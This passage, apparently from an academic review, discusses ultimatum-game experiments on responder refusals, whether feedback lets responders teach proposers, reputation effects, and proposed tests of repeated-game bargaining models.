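The 192 participants, in Jerusalem and Bonn, played a game in which the proposer could either split ten points equally or keep eight and offer two. Responders could refuse only the unequal offer. Each session had eight proposers and eight responders, who kept their roles for eight rounds and met each person in the other role once. In the open version, proposers saw each response immediately. In the covered version, they learned only their total earnings, after the last round.

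Responders in the covered version cannot teach anyone by refusing, but they still refused 22.5 per cent of unequal offers, averaged over the six sessions. In the open version, the average was 40.6 per cent. Abbink and colleagues attribute the refusals in the covered version to resistance to unfairness, and the additional refusals in the open version to responders trying to build a reputation for toughness as a group.

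The difference is large but uncertain. Refusal rates in the open sessions ranged from 10 to 80 per cent, and the comparison between versions has a p-value of 0.051. Visibility may also matter because an angry responder may want the proposer to know about the punishment, regardless of any effect on later offers.

Timing should help distinguish these explanations, because teaching loses its value as the last round approaches. Across all open sessions, the refusal rate fell from about 40 per cent in the first four rounds to 29 per cent in the last four, and in the final two rounds it was close to the covered rate. However, within sessions the rate fell by only about five percentage points on average, and in one session it rose slightly. Much of the overall fall occurred because proposers in the toughest session mostly stopped making unequal offers, so that session counted for less in the later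 total. The overall figures therefore overstate the evidence that individual responders stopped teaching near the end.

Self-interest cannot explain teaching in this experiment, since a responder never meets the same proposer again and only other responders benefit. In a fixed pair, the responder who gives up points by refusing also receives the better offers. If one refusal permanently raised a proposer's offer from two points to five, the responder would gain more than they lost by refusing, even with only one round left. If the same proposer returned only a quarter of the time, it would take three remaining rounds. Refusals should therefore be more common in fixed pairs than in the open version, which fits the extra conflict that Slembeck found.

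### Do proposers change their offers?

The argument for refusing also depends on proposers reacting to refusals, and in the open version they did. Abbink and colleagues counted how often proposers switched from an unequal offer to an equal one in the next round. The table compares their results with the behaviour of a complier proposer. For this comparison, a refusal counts as a high demand and an acceptance of two points counts as a low one.

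| What happened to the last unequal offer | Complier proposer offers an equal split next | Participants offered an equal split next |
|---|---|---|
| Responder refused it | always | 35 of 79 times (44%) |
| Responder accepted it | never | 16 of 140 times (11%) |

The gap was in the same direction in all six sessions and averaged 29 percentage points within a session. Proposers thus moved in the complier's direction, but more than half of them repeated the unequal offer after a refusal. We cannot tell from the counts whether some proposers always copied and others never did, or whether most proposers reacted some of the time.

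The change was also short-lived. Proposers followed 46 per cent of equal offers with an unequal one, compared with 47 per cent in the covered version, where they had no refusals to learn from.

These rates allow an estimate of whether refusing unequal offers would earn a responder more in a lasting relationship. Suppose a responder faces one proposer indefinitely, and that proposer switches between offers at the rates in the open version. A responder who accepts everything would receive an equal offer in about 20 per cent of rounds and earn 2.60 points per round. One who refuses every unequal offer would receive an equal offer in 49 per cent of rounds but earn only 2.45 points per round, because the gain from more equal offers does not quite make up for the points lost by refusing.

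With the other rates unchanged, refusing would become profitable if proposers switched after about 50 per cent of refusals instead of 44. If δ were 0.9, for an average relationship of ten rounds, they would have to switch after about 57 per cent. Proposers in a fixed pair have more reason to switch than those in this experiment, because the person who has just refused will also answer the next offer. Since a modest increase in switching would make refusal profitable, the switching rate in fixed pairs is important to measure.

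Comparisons between whole sessions suggest a similar conclusion. In the open version, equal offers increased most where responders had refused most often in the first half. But responders tended to earn the most when refusals were either very rare or very common. They did worst when they refused about 37.5 per cent of unequal offers, the rate at which proposers earn the same from either offer. Near that rate, they lost money on many refusals without persuading enough proposers to switch to equal offers. Abbink and colleagues caution that twelve sessions are too few to establish this pattern.

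### Feedback can make offers less fair

Proposers made equal offers 49.8 per cent of the time in the covered version and 35.7 per cent in the open one, even though in the open version they could see the responses and met more resistance. The closing discussion in the paper by Abbink and colleagues reverses this difference, but their session results and statistical tests both show more equal offers in the covered version.

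The difference appeared in the first round, before anyone had experienced a refusal. About 71 per cent of proposers began with an equal offer in the covered version, compared with 50 per cent in the open one. Abbink and colleagues suggest that proposers who receive feedback use unequal offers to test how responders will react. Without feedback, proposers can't learn from such a test, so cautious ones choose the certain five points.

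In the covered version, proposers who cautiously made equal offers earned less than they could have. An unequal offer earned the proposer about 6.2 points on average, but proposers had no way to find this out. In the open version, unequal offers earned about 5.1 points over the first seven rounds, nearly the same as equal ones. Refusals had removed most of the advantage of unequal offers but had not made equal offers clearly better.

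In the reactive models, such tests make a high demand worthwhile when proposers cannot see it. People in the open sessions tested far more often than in the 1 or 10 per cent of rounds assumed in the earlier calculations. Frequent tests keep refusals useful to responders, but each test is an unfair offer, and many end with both players getting nothing.

### A tough reputation without more conflict

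Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *Reasons for Conflict*, found that people invest in a reputation for tough bargaining, but that this does not automatically lead to more conflict. They explain that bargainers know much more about an opponent with a reputation than about an anonymous one. A proposer who knows that a responder refuses anything below four points can offer four. The responder's toughness then leads to a better offer instead of a failed bargain, so a count of failed bargains can miss it.

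Partners in a fixed pair have to learn from each other what the other will accept, and failed bargains are one way to do so. Conflict should then be most frequent in the early rounds and decline as they learn. If it stays high, the players are probably still trying to outlast each other. An average over all rounds cannot distinguish between these two cases.

The 100-round experiment by Avrahami and colleagues, in which proposers saw every demand, comes closer to play with fixed partners. Partners changed, but the groups were so small that each pair met about 25 times on average. A responder who taught a proposer to offer more could therefore expect to benefit later, unlike a responder in the experiment by Abbink and colleagues.

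Avrahami and colleagues thought that concern for reputation might produce the kind of conflict Slembeck had reported, especially in groups that also saw the median offer and demand of the other pairs. This extra information did not escalate conflict. In both versions, people had to learn to share equally, and equal offers and demands became much more common over roughly the first 50 rounds.

Some participants did not need to learn this. Of the 64 proposers, 27 always offered a fair share, and 21 of the 64 responders always demanded one, much like the always-high players in the models. Other responders appear to have been more strategic. Avrahami and colleagues report in their working paper that demands fell near the end, when a reputation was no longer useful. The drop was largest in the groups that saw only their own results.

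A shorter future therefore seems to have made responders less demanding, as the shadow-of-the-future argument predicts. But the experiment cannot show why its participants reached equal splits while Slembeck's had more conflict. Visible demands, changing partners and previous experience with ultimatum games may each have helped. An experiment that varied only whether participants changed partners, with the same feedback and number of rounds, would separate the effect of changing partners from that of visible demands.

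### Which predictions remain untested

The most distinctive prediction of Mandal and colleagues is that two compliers should resist low offers in short games but lose to them in long ones. Testing this requires a game that ends at random, with the chance of another round varying between groups. Abbink and colleagues used a fixed eight rounds, which does not provide this comparison. The experiments on the shadow of the future that Patra and colleagues cite concern the prisoner's dilemma and sharing among children.

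The offers used by Abbink and colleagues would suit such a test. With h = 0.5 and l = 0.2, the critical value of δ is 0.625, so an experimenter could compare δ = 0.5 with δ = 0.75, which give two and four expected rounds. The table uses the model's payoffs to show how a player's score changes when that player makes the low move in every round instead of the high one.

| Who plays low, and against whom | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.75 |
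|---|---|---|
| Proposer, against a complier responder | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| Proposer, against an always-high responder | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Responder, against a complier proposer who sees every demand | −0.15 | −0.225 |
| Responder, against a proposer who offers half and never sees the demand | 0 | 0 |

An experimenter could use computer-controlled partners that follow these rules exactly to see whether people learn to make low offers to a complier responder in the longer game and avoid them in the shorter one. This would test how people respond to the incentives, but not whether real responders behave like compliers. If few real responders lower their demands after a low offer, the critical value has little practical importance.

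In *Joint decision-making and punishment in the repeated Ultimatum Game*, Ghorab (2024) had people respond to offers from an inflexible opponent. This design can measure how persistently people refuse, but it cannot show whether persistence would lead to better offers, because the proposer never improves them.

The theory depends equally on complier proposers, who are supposed to punish responders who lower their demands. The experiment by Abbink and colleagues could not detect this punishment because, after an equal offer, even proposers in the open version did not learn whether the responder would have accepted less. Testing the prediction would require fixed pairs, with responders' demands visible to proposers in one group and hidden in another.

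Such an experiment could also look for the slow loss of high demands that undermines fair populations in the models. Responders would state their demands privately each round, even while the proposer kept offering half. If proposers' reactions keep demands high, private demands could fall while those the proposer can see stay near half. If both stayed near half, a dislike of unfair offers would be a more likely explanation than fear of losing fair offers later.
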